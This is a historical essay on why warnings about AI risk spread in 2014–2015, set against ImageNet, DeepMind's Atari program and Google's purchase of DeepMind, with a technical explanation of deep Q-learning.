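# Why AI risk went mainstream in 2014–2015, and whether DeepMind's Atari results and sale to Google set it off

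## The warnings and the AI advances of 2012–2015 in order

Between April 2014 and July 2015, the idea that artificial intelligence might endanger humanity spread from a few small research institutes to newspapers, bestseller lists and a $10 million research programme. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates publicly voiced this worry. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on it, *Superintelligence*, which became a New York Times bestseller.

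AI was also advancing quickly in the same years. From 2012, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers to learn from raw data such as pixels, became the leading approach to image recognition. DeepMind, a young London company, built a program that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score, and Google bought the company in January 2014. These advances may have caused the alarm, as some of the people involved thought, but much else was happening in those months.

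### What AI risk meant in 2014, and who worked on it

AI risk here means the danger that AI far more capable than people escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The argument was roughly as follows. No law of physics stops a machine from out-thinking a human brain. A machine good enough at designing machines could improve its own design, then use that improvement to make another, as the statistician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965. The result might be a *superintelligence*, an intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field. It would pursue whatever goals its builders had given it, and if they had specified those goals badly, people might be unable to stop it.

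The wave of warnings opened with a newspaper article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, in which Hawking and three co-authors wrote that AI's "long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Musk gave a more technical warning, quoted by Geier (2014) in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, about a machine that improves itself recursively while its "utility function", the formula for what it tries to maximise, is detrimental to humanity.

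Few people thought human-level AI was close. In a 2012–13 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, AI experts' median estimates were a 10% chance of it by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018).

People also used the phrase "AI risk" more loosely. Hawking and his co-authors wrote about autonomous weapons and lost jobs before discussing loss of control. The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* used the term to cover deliberate misuse as well as catastrophic accidents. This matters when counting how many people feared AI. The best-known open letter of the period, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention superintelligence or extinction. Its signatories agreed that research on making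 AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, which they could believe without being afraid of AI.

Hawking and his co-authors complained that little serious research on these questions took place outside non-profit institutes, and named four. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in California in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on what he called friendly AI. Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which dates from 2005, according to Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), and closed in 2024. At Cambridge, the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. The newest was the Future of Life Institute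 (FLI) in Boston, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others set up in spring 2014.

The warnings came from overlapping groups of people. Three of the article's four authors, Hawking, Tegmark and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, were on CSER's advisory board when it was published (University of Cambridge, 2014). Musk also advised CSER.

### The chronology

This section uses four events to represent the progress of AI. In October 2012 a deep-learning team won the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in labelling photographs, with an error rate of 15.3% against the runner-up's 26.2% (ImageNet, 2012). *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) says this success is commonly credited with deep learning's rise. In December 2013 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced DeepMind's Atari player, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement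 Learning*. It combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward such as a game score. Within weeks Google bought DeepMind, for $400–500 million according to press reports cited in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). In February 2015 DeepMind published a fuller version of the Atari work in the journal *Nature*, and Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) presented that work to a general audience in *From Pixels to Actions*.

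| Date | Warnings | Advances in AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | | A deep-learning team wins the ImageNet challenge |
| December 2013 | | DeepMind posts its Atari preprint |
| 27 January 2014 | | Google confirms that it has bought DeepMind |
| 19 April and 1 May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek publish their article, in the Huffington Post and then The Independent | |
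| 17 June 2014 | Musk tells CNBC that he invests in AI companies to keep an eye on them | |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain | |
| 2 August 2014 | Musk recommends the book and calls AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons | |
| 1 September 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out in the United States | |
| October 2014 | Musk guesses that AI is humanity's biggest existential threat | |
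| November 2014 | Musk names DeepMind as grounds for alarm, in an online comment that soon disappears | |
| 2–5 January 2015 | FLI gathers AI researchers and people worried about AI in Puerto Rico | |
| 11 January 2015 | FLI's open letter appears; its signatories come to include Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak | |
| 15 January 2015 | News of Musk's $10 million for AI safety research | |
| 28 January 2015 | Gates says that he, too, is concerned about superintelligence | |
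| 25 February 2015 | | DeepMind presents the *Nature* version of its Atari work |
| 1 July 2015 | FLI announces grants to 37 research teams | |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Pueyo dates the Hawking article to 19 April 2014, when the Huffington Post ran it, but many readers know the version that Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published in The Independent on 1 May. Pueyo also dates the creation of FLI to May, but Hawking and his colleagues already listed it among the four institutes in the 1 May version, so it must have existed in some form a little earlier.

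The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) dates Musk's remark about nuclear weapons to 2 August, while East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) dates it to 3 August, presumably because of time zones. On either date, he was recommending the book about a month before its American release.

The only discrepancy that could seriously mislead a reader is the date of the open letter. FLI's web page dates it 28 October 2015, which would place it after the grants that grew out of it. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) shows that the letter was already out by 11 January, when CSER reported it with more than 70 signatures.

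### What the order rules out

The *Nature* paper, published on 25 February 2015, came too late to have set off the wave. By then Hawking, Bostrom, Musk and Gates had all warned about AI, the Puerto Rico meeting was over, and the open letter had been out for six weeks. The July grants came later, but most of the money for them was Musk's, and CSER (2015) had reported his gift on 15 January. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, an early 2015 post on LessWrong, a web forum where many of those worried about AI met, forecast "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream", which implies that 2014 had already been one. If DeepMind's Atari results did set off the wave, it must have been through the much less famous preprint of December 2013.

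DeepMind's Atari preprint appeared four months before the Hawking article, and Google bought the company twelve weeks before it. Those gaps are about what one would expect if busy people had heard the news, thought about it and written something. The ImageNet result fits less well because it came eighteen months before the article.

But none of the four advances in the table explains the timing of the densest cluster of warnings. The Puerto Rico meeting, the letter, Musk's gift and Gates's remark all came within 27 days of each other in January 2015, almost a year after the purchase and shortly before the *Nature* paper. The meeting had been scheduled for that month, which explains the timing fairly well.

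The entries in the warnings column are also not independent of one another. Musk's August message recommended Bostrom's book. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reported that Gates said in his answer that he agreed with Musk. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Musk decided to fund the research programme because so many AI researchers agreed on the open letter. A warning made in response to another warning is little evidence of how people were reacting to AI. The early warnings are therefore better evidence than the later ones, because there were fewer previous warnings to respond to.

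### Why coming first does not make an event a trigger

A *trigger* is an event without which the wave would have come clearly later or been much smaller. Calling Google's purchase of DeepMind a trigger is therefore a claim about what 2014 and 2015 would have looked like without it, if everything else had stayed the same. Dates can't establish that an event was a trigger, but they can rule it out, as they do for the *Nature* paper.

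The film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a character caught up in a runaway AI, was in cinemas when the Hawking article appeared, and the article opens by mentioning it. Without the film, the article might well have needed a different opening, and perhaps would not have run in the newspaper at all. But Bostrom's book would still have come out in July, and Musk would very likely still have spoken out, so the film probably prompted only that one article.

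So many advances preceded the warnings that it is hard to tell which of them, if any, prompted them. In the article, Hawking and his co-authors mention self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. AI news was so frequent in those years that a warning in any month would have followed some advance. Hindsight adds to the difficulty, because DeepMind's later fame makes its early work look like the obvious turning point. Pueyo, an ecologist writing at the time, compiled a chronology of how the idea of superintelligence had spread up to August 2015. Its entries for 2012 to 2015 cover people, books, institutes, letters and money, but not ImageNet, the Atari program or the sale of DeepMind. One outsider's list is thin evidence, but it shows that the connection between these advances and the warnings was not obvious to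 everyone then.

Some earlier developments were *background conditions*, which made people readier to listen without determining when the wave of warnings would come. The most likely example is the general rise of deep learning. In February 2015, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, attributed the timing to progress in deep learning and other statistical methods, which had made distant effects on society suddenly seem pressing (Ó hÉigeartaigh 2015, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*). He may well have been right, but that progress was spread over several years. Only one entry in the ImageNet challenge used deep learning in 2012, and nearly every entry did by 2014. Such gradual progress can explain why people were more willing to listen in 2014 than in 2009, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the first big article came in April 2014 rather than a year earlier or later.

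### Five explanations and four tests

There are five competing explanations. The most familiar is that technical results such as ImageNet and the Atari preprint convinced informed people that AI had started to move, and they spoke up. The second is that acquisitions and hiring set off the discussion, because outsiders who could not judge a research paper could see what Google was willing to pay for DeepMind. The third is that DeepMind's investors, including Musk, had seen progress inside the company that was hidden from everyone else. The fourth is that Bostrom's long preparation of *Superintelligence* set the timing, and the discussion would have started in 2014 whatever DeepMind had done. The fifth is that a small group of well-connected people made the subject respectable by arranging the articles, the meeting, the letter and the money.

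These explanations are hard to tell apart because they involve many of the same people. Musk invested in DeepMind before Google bought it (Weiss, *Elon Musk*, 2014), and he later promoted the book, spoke in Puerto Rico and funded the grants. DeepMind's three founders sold the company, which had built the Atari program, and then served on the scientific organising committee for Puerto Rico, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Four questions help to separate the explanations.

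*Did the speakers know of the event?* If Hawking had never heard of the Atari preprint, it did not influence him directly, though a co-author could have read it and passed on the excitement. An event the speakers didn't know about is unlikely to have prompted their warnings. Knowing about an event is much weaker evidence that it did, because anyone who followed technology news in January 2014 knew that Google had bought DeepMind.

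Musk named DeepMind explicitly. In a deleted comment from November 2014, preserved in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, he told readers that without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" they had no idea how fast AI was progressing. The evidence is less clear for others. Newspaper writers choose examples their readers will recognise, which may not be the ones that changed the writers' own minds. A warning that doesn't mention DeepMind is also weak evidence that DeepMind had no influence, especially if the warning is a short reply. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* recounts that Gates was answering a Reddit user who had asked how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Nobody had asked him what led him to his view.

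If the Atari program was good reason for alarm, the researchers who understood it best should have been among the first to worry, and it seems a little strange that the wave of concern began with physicists and entrepreneurs. This is an imperfect test, because researchers' careers and reputations depend on the work, which gives them a motive to play down its dangers. It is also hard to say what counts as a reaction. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, all signed the open letter, but it was so mild that their signatures don't show whether they were worried.

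A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and no run of open letters and research grants followed. If comparable results in other years also left the public unmoved, then a result alone was not enough in 2014, and something else about that year must be part of the explanation. No two cases match exactly, though, and an event that has little effect in one decade can have a large effect in the next because the audience has changed. The closest comparison came in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in front of a very large audience, many of whom had by then heard the warnings.

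## The case that technical results set it off: ImageNet and the Atari program

For most of its history, AI depended on what people programmed into it. According to an essay in the London Review of Books (2016), the usual way to write a chess program was to identify the principles of sound play and encode them. Such a program can become very strong at chess, but it can do nothing else, and a program for another task has to be written from scratch. While AI worked this way, a person could accept the whole argument about superintelligence and still think it wasn't urgent.

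The technical explanation of the 2014–2015 wave is that this changed publicly within about fourteen months. In October 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet challenge after learning from raw pixels what to look for in a photograph. In December 2013 DeepMind reported that one learning method, given only the screen, the score and a list of possible moves, had learned to play seven video games. If machines can learn from raw data, and the same method works on one task after another, then experts no longer have to work out each subject by hand before machines can gain new abilities. Those abilities depend mostly on more data and faster computers, which were coming anyway.

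The Atari program is more worrying than the image classifier because it acted. An image classifier only labels photographs, whereas DeepMind's program chose moves to raise a score, and its builders did not decide which moves those would be. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. DeepMind's later version learned to dig a tunnel at one side, so that the ball went behind the wall and destroyed it from the back. This is harmless, but the argument about superintelligence concerns a machine that is extremely good at maximising whatever its builders told it to maximise, and the Atari program was a small working example of that type. Musk's worry about a detrimental "utility function" concerns programs built this way.

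The technical results could also have set off the wider concern without much publicity. It would have been enough for a few well-informed people to read the papers and then talk to someone like Hawking or Musk.

### What happened in the ImageNet challenge

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the challenge's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, explains that they collected photographs from Flickr and search engines and recruited online workers to label them. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million of these pictures, sorted into 1,000 categories, then ran them on test pictures whose labels the organisers withheld.

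Each picture had one official label but might show several things. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a program that answers "apple" is not really wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per picture. The *top-5 error* is the share of test pictures for which all five guesses were wrong. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
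|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% |

The 2011 winner relied on formulas that people had designed for summarising the contents of an image. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at Toronto, instead trained a deep network with 60 million adjustable numbers directly on the colour values of the pixels. Their network is now known as AlexNet. (The 15.3% often quoted for it belongs to a version that they trained on extra pictures.)

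The runner-up in 2012, a Tokyo team using hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. This is a better comparison than the 2011 winner because all the 2012 teams faced the same test, while the organisers had changed some of the categories since 2011. The runner-up's result also shows that the older approach had stalled, since it was slightly worse than the best result of 2011.

Specialists noticed at once. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined, and the vast majority of entries used deep networks. Russakovsky and her colleagues reasonably call 2012 a turning point.

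Another problem with ImageNet as an explanation of the public alarm, besides its date, is that no single year stands out. The error rate kept falling, and the proportional fall from 2013 to 2014 (43%) was larger than the celebrated one from 2011 to 2012 (36%). The best programs were also still worse than people at this fairly narrow task when Hawking and Musk first spoke up. A trained person gets about 5% of the pictures wrong, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and programs did not do better than that until 2015. In the hardest categories, which included hooks and water bottles, even the best program for each category was as little as 59% accurate.

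The 2012 ImageNet result was still important. It led researchers in the field to change their methods, and without it DeepMind might not have built the kind of Atari program it did. But to find the result alarming, a person had to reason from recognizing photographs to learning in general, and from there to machines that act.

### How the Atari program learned

DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, covered some of that distance. An Atari console draws a new picture sixty times a second. Mnih and colleagues (2013 preprint) shrank these pictures to 84 by 84 grey pixels and fed the network four recent ones at a time, because a single picture cannot show which way a ball is moving.

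The network turned the four pictures into one number for each available joystick action (4 to 18, depending on the game). Each number was an estimate of how many points the program would collect from then on if it took that action and then played as well as possible. At the start of training, the program moved entirely at random. Over the first million frames, the researchers reduced the share of random moves to one in ten, and the rest of the time the program took the action with the highest number. The random moves gave it a chance to find better actions than the ones it currently rated highest.

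Points that come later count for less. If the program receives rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ at successive steps, their combined value is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.99 in the 2015 version. The quantity $Q(s,a)$ is the expected value of this sum when the program takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays perfectly from there.

The difficulty is that nobody can supply the right values of $Q$. An ImageNet picture came with a label, but no one can look at a Breakout screen and say what moving left is worth. Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan described in 1992, gets round this by comparing each estimate with a slightly better-informed estimate from one step later. Suppose the program takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives reward $r$, and ends up in situation $s'$. The method then computes a target,

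$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Training adjusts the network so as to reduce the squared gap $(y - Q(s,a))^2$.

Here is one update with invented numbers. The ball is about to hit a brick, and the network's estimate for moving left is 2.0. The program moves left, the brick disappears and the score goes up. DeepMind counted every gain in score as 1 during training, whatever the game awarded, so $r = 1$. On the next screen the network's estimates are 2.5 for left, 2.8 for staying still and 3.0 for right. The target is therefore

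$$y = 1 + 0.99 \times 3.0 = 3.97.$$

The old estimate was too low by 1.97. If the adjustment closes a tenth of that gap, the new estimate for moving left is about 2.20.

The target is partly a guess, because the 3.0 in it was also an estimate. But it includes the point the program has just scored, which the old estimate did not. Over millions of updates, this information spreads back from the moments when points arrive to the earlier moves that made them possible.

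Researchers had known for years that when this procedure was used with a neural network, the estimates could oscillate or grow without limit. One cause is that successive screens are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order keeps learning from almost the same example. Another is a feedback loop, in which the estimates influence which screens the network trains on next. If the current estimates favour moving left, most of the screens that follow will come from the left side of the game, and the network will learn little about the rest.

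DeepMind's remedy was *experience replay*. At each step, the program stored the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a memory covering the latest million frames. For each update it drew 32 of these records at random, which mixed old and new experience. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched replay off.

By 2015 DeepMind had added a second safeguard, the *target network*. In the example above, the update that raised the estimate for moving left would probably also raise the estimates for the very similar next screen, because the same weights produce both. If the 3.0 became 3.2, the target would rise from 3.97 to about 4.17, moving away as the network's estimate approached it. The 2015 version therefore computed its targets with a frozen copy of the network, which it refreshed only at intervals, so the target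 stayed at 3.97 until the next refresh.

Hardly any of these parts were new. About twenty years earlier, a backgammon program called TD-Gammon had used a small neural network and a similar learning rule to reach a superhuman level by playing against itself. Attempts to do the same in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. DeepMind showed that a large network could learn in roughly this way from raw pixels without the training becoming unstable. Although most people just saw a computer playing Space Invaders, specialists could see progress on an old problem.

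### What the two Atari papers reported

The preprint covered seven games. The table gives average scores, except for the human player, whose score is the median after about two hours of play on each game.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier reinforcement learner | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
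| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the earlier reinforcement learners on all seven games, but DeepMind reported a lead on only six because an evolutionary method had a higher best score on Space Invaders. DQN beat the human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong.

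The program scored far higher than earlier programs, but on the bottom three games it also scored far below the human. Mnih and his colleagues thought those games were harder because they require a strategy that extends over a long time. Someone who read the preprint in December 2013 could reasonably have been impressed by how general the method was and still have thought that human-level AI was a long way off.

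The fuller paper appeared in *Nature* in February 2015. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, extended the experiment to 49 games and compared DQN with a professional games tester, who had about two hours of practice on each. They put every result on a common scale:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

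On this scale, random play scores 0% and the human tester scores 100%. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games, and it scored above 75% on 29 games. DeepMind chose 75% as the threshold for performance broadly comparable with a human's. The same formula applied to the preprint's scores gives about 560% for Breakout and 6% for Seaquest, so "human-level" loosely describes very uneven results.

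The evidence supports the claim that the program learned without knowing the rules, but the claim that one program learned many tasks needs qualifying. As The Conversation's *Machines master classic video games without being told the rules* pointed out, the program started with no knowledge of bats, balls or lasers. But DeepMind trained a different network for each game, so a network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. The networks shared the same architecture, learning rule and settings. The team had chosen the settings by trying them out on five of the games. Each network also needed 50 million frames of training, or about 38 days of play. When Choi interviewed him for *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch*, Hassabis called DQN "a single general-learning system", which is fair if "system" means the method the networks shared.

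The best-known failure was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything. DQN scored zero, according to *Nature DQN*, a set of online notes on the paper. When no points arrive, the reward $r$ in the learning rule is always 0, so every target is based only on the program's own guesses about later rewards. The program could have reached its first reward only through random moves, which had a tiny chance of producing the whole sequence. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got better results by starting the program from points that human players had already reached, which fits this explanation.

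Discounting also made it harder for the program to plan far ahead. It discounted rewards by 1% per action and chose about fifteen actions a second, so a reward one minute away counted for $0.99^{900}$, or roughly a ten-thousandth, of an immediate one. A program with such a short horizon is far from the scheming machine described in the warnings. Researchers later overcame these limits, but *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on a set of 57 Atari games to 2020.

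### Who had heard of the Atari program

Only the preprint came out early enough to be the Atari paper that set off the wave, so it matters how many people had heard of it by April 2014. Mnih and colleagues wrote it for a deep-learning workshop at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, where the audience would have been specialists.

Press coverage from the following weeks suggests that it had not spread much further. Two articles covered DeepMind because Google had bought it. *Deep Learning* (Scott, 2014), published on 31 January 2014, a few days after Google confirmed the purchase, called the company somewhat secretive and found it unclear what it did. *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014), published on 5 February, did mention the seven games, but used the paper only as a "window into its progress" after the purchase.

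The paper was still fairly obscure more than a year after the preprint appeared. In September 2014, a University of Tartu group trying to rebuild the program wrote in Robohub's *Artificial General Intelligence that plays Atari video games* (2014) that the preprint was almost all anyone knew about DeepMind. That December, Climateer Investing's *DeepMind* (2014) reprinted an MIT Technology Review profile that described DeepMind as "little-known" when Google bought it. In January 2015, Mind Hacks' *Pwned by a self learning AI* (2015) still gave readers the paper's title and explained from scratch what the program did.

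There is some evidence on the other side. According to the essay in the London Review of Books, DeepMind was "mainly famous for DQN" when Google bought it. But the essay dates from August 2016, after DeepMind had become a household name, while Scott was writing in the week of the purchase. Both could be right if DeepMind was then famous only among people who worked on machine learning.

A demonstration is easier to grasp than a table of scores, and some people saw one. Scientific American's *AI Software Teaches Itself Video Games* directs readers to a short smartphone clip of Hassabis showing the Breakout player to a technology conference in 2014. The clip conveys the result's appeal much better than the preprint does. Investors and prospective buyers could also learn things about DeepMind that outsiders could not. A warning might therefore have started from something its author saw or heard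 in private, although in that case access to the company mattered more than the published result.

The preprint was too obscure for its account of a machine teaching itself Atari games to have alarmed the public or the press. A few insiders may still have been impressed by it and spread the word. It may also have had an indirect effect. According to the London Review of Books essay, DeepMind's approach impressed Google, so the Atari work may have helped bring about the purchase, and the purchase may have alarmed people who never read the paper. In that case the Atari work would be part of the cause, but the sale would explain why those people spoke up when they did.

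Reactions to the *Nature* paper give a rough idea of how people responded when they did hear about the program. The paper came with videos, free code and wide press coverage, and it reported much stronger results than the preprint. The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial intelligence can learn Atari games from scratch, say scientists* (2015) opens by asking whether a robot uprising is coming and answers that one may be, but only at the arcade. Choi's article described possible improvements to search, translation and mobile apps. Hassabis told Rebecca Jacobson, in a report carried by the American broadcaster PBS, that the work was a "first baby step" towards general-purpose machines.

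Coverage of the Atari results in February 2015 was mostly cheerful, which suggests that they weren't frightening in themselves. This is weak evidence, because reporters on a science story tend to follow the researchers' lead, and a joke about a robot uprising may only mean that readers had spent the past ten months hearing about the real worry. Still, if the earlier, obscure paper caused as much alarm as the technical explanation claims, it is hard to explain why the better-publicised and more impressive one caused so little.

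### A student whom deep learning did alarm

Deep learning frightened some people directly. In late 2012, just after the ImageNet win, a recent graduate who was thinking of giving up on a career in music took Hinton's online course on neural networks. The graduate had assumed that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. While taking the course, they cut that estimate to a couple of decades, in a single afternoon according to their memoir. By 2013 they were a master's student in deep learning at the University of Montreal, one of the best places in the world to study it.

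Here, as the technical explanation describes, a person learned that machines could now work out their own representations of raw data, concluded from this that AI was closer than it had seemed, and became alarmed. This happened more than a year before the first big newspaper article and well before *Superintelligence*. The account relies on a memory more than a decade old, and people tend to remember their changes of mind as neater than they were, but the move to Montreal is at least consistent with it.

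But the ImageNet result affected the student as it did partly because of earlier beliefs. The student had met a follower of the futurist Ray Kurzweil at college in 2007 and had believed since then that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history. The student was also already worried that competition would push people into replacing themselves with machines. The 2012 result changed only when the student expected AI to arrive. Someone without those beliefs would have seen only a better image classifier. The student was most impressed by a different demonstration, a network that wrote rambling text one character at a time and made up plausible new words. It appears in no list of the period's landmark events.

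The other students in the Montreal laboratory knew the same results, probably better than the new student did. When one of them asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, the new student replied that it would eat the earth, and the others reacted as if this were lunacy. By the new student's account, they had hardly thought about the question.

We can't easily tell how many others reacted as this student did, because people who were privately alarmed and kept quiet left no trace. As far as the student knows, only one person had previously gone into AI largely out of worry about human extinction. That count surely misses some people, but if the true figure was anywhere near it, the ImageNet result led very few people to enter the field for that reason.

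The converts also did little to start a public discussion. The student kept fairly quiet at first and remembers only a few conversations about the danger before Bostrom's book came out. The long argument in the laboratory, an email thread with 66 replies, began even later, after a senior researcher circulated an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

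## The case that money set it off: Google's purchase of DeepMind and the hiring race

According to the explanation based on money, people outside the field noticed AI because the richest technology companies had begun to spend heavily on it. Few of these people could judge a paper on reinforcement learning, but they could all see that $400 million was a lot for Google to pay for DeepMind, which had about fifty employees and nothing to sell. Some then asked what the companies thought they were buying.

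In early 2016, a machine-learning researcher who had helped to organise the NIPS conference said that Google's purchase of DeepMind had set off events that led to a public debate about how far away superintelligence was. In this account, Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and read Bostrom's book, became convinced that AI threatened humanity, and other people who knew little about the technology then joined in. The researchers who had built the recent systems found the idea ridiculous, because those systems did things like recognising speech and objects.

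This account doesn't make clear what the purchase contributed to Musk's change of mind, since he had invested in DeepMind before the sale and could have read Bostrom's book whoever owned the company. But the researcher did see how the debate reached the field. At the NIPS banquet in 2014, a group of colleagues discussed what the debate might do to their work. They agreed that they had to take part, or someone else would speak for them.

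The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) similarly said the machine-learning boom began "in earnest" with Google's AI deals. But that claim is about investment, which can boom without making people afraid of AI.

### The hiring race

The hiring race began with an auction in December 2012, two months after the ImageNet win. Hinton sold his company, DNNresearch, in a room at Harrah's in Lake Tahoe, according to Metz (2021) in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*. The company had no product and consisted of Hinton and the two students who had built AlexNet with him, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton* lists the bidders as Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and DeepMind, which was itself for sale about a year later. Google won and paid $44 million.

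Google's purchase of Geoffrey Hinton's startup became public in March 2013. Hinton planned to keep teaching part-time in Toronto and to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation" (AFP, *Google buys machine learning startup*, 2013). Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, recalled offering him the chance to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's (MIT Technology Review, *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?*, 2014).

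Facebook set up a deep-learning group in September 2013, and at the NIPS conference that December it announced that LeCun would run its research centre. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, came to the conference with uniformed guards, and one researcher complained that this crossed a boundary between universities and Silicon Valley. According to *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?* (Braun, 2014), DeepMind showed its Atari player at a workshop there, which Zuckerberg attended. Amazon had also set up a research lab, with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and later that year Baidu hired Andrew Ng, a Stanford researcher who had worked with Google.

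All these companies wanted the same few people. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said in Businessweek's *The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines* (2014) that Microsoft had gone from four full-time deep-learning experts to 70 in three years and would have hired more if it could have found them. He said a top expert cost about as much as a top quarterback prospect in American football. Bengio estimated that there were only about 50 experts in the world, about a dozen of them at DeepMind. He must have been using a narrower definition of an expert than Lee, since Microsoft alone had 70. Braun, a machine-learning researcher, guessed that the number was in the low hundreds.

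By Bengio's count, a price of $400 million works out to about $33 million per expert, more than double the roughly $15 million per person that Google had paid for Hinton's company a year earlier. If DeepMind's other employees are included, the figure falls to about $8 million each. So although most of the money was clearly for people, it is hard to say whether the price of talent had gone up.

### The price of DeepMind and the rival offer

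Nobody outside the deal knew what Google had paid. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014) reported for Reuters that a Google spokesman declined to comment on the price. The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind* (2014) first gave it as $400 million (£242 million), then changed it the same day to £400 million ($650 million). The Independent's *Google buys UK artificial intelligence start-up DeepMind for £400m* made the same correction. Some reporters had presumably confused dollars with pounds, since the number stayed at 400 while the currency changed. The American press mostly reported $400–500 million. The Economist later gave a rumoured $600 million, as did Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine investigation.

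Accounts of Facebook's rival bid conflict too. The Guardian repeated a report that Facebook had tried and failed to buy DeepMind in December 2012. Braun heard from people at the December 2013 workshop that both companies were interested but that the talks with Facebook had led nowhere. He wondered whether Facebook had wanted only some of the staff. *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), published by USI, the Swiss university where DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg took his doctorate, cites analysts who thought Google had offered better terms. But Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) reports that Facebook offered more money.

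The last two accounts may both be right, because Hassabis wanted other things besides money. According to Hodson, DeepMind had plenty of cash and didn't need to sell, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would keep the company independent inside Google. Hassabis told Fortune that he and his colleagues knew they were "sort of underselling", but that Google's computing power would speed up their work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual tasks as well as a person. Twelve years after the sale, when the prediction already looked very good, he also recalled telling Google's chief executive, Larry Page, that this might turn out to be the most important purchase Google had ever made.

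### The ethics board

The terms of the sale included an ethics board. The technology site The Information broke the story, and The Guardian reported on the day the sale was confirmed that Google had agreed to set up the board to make sure the technology was not abused.

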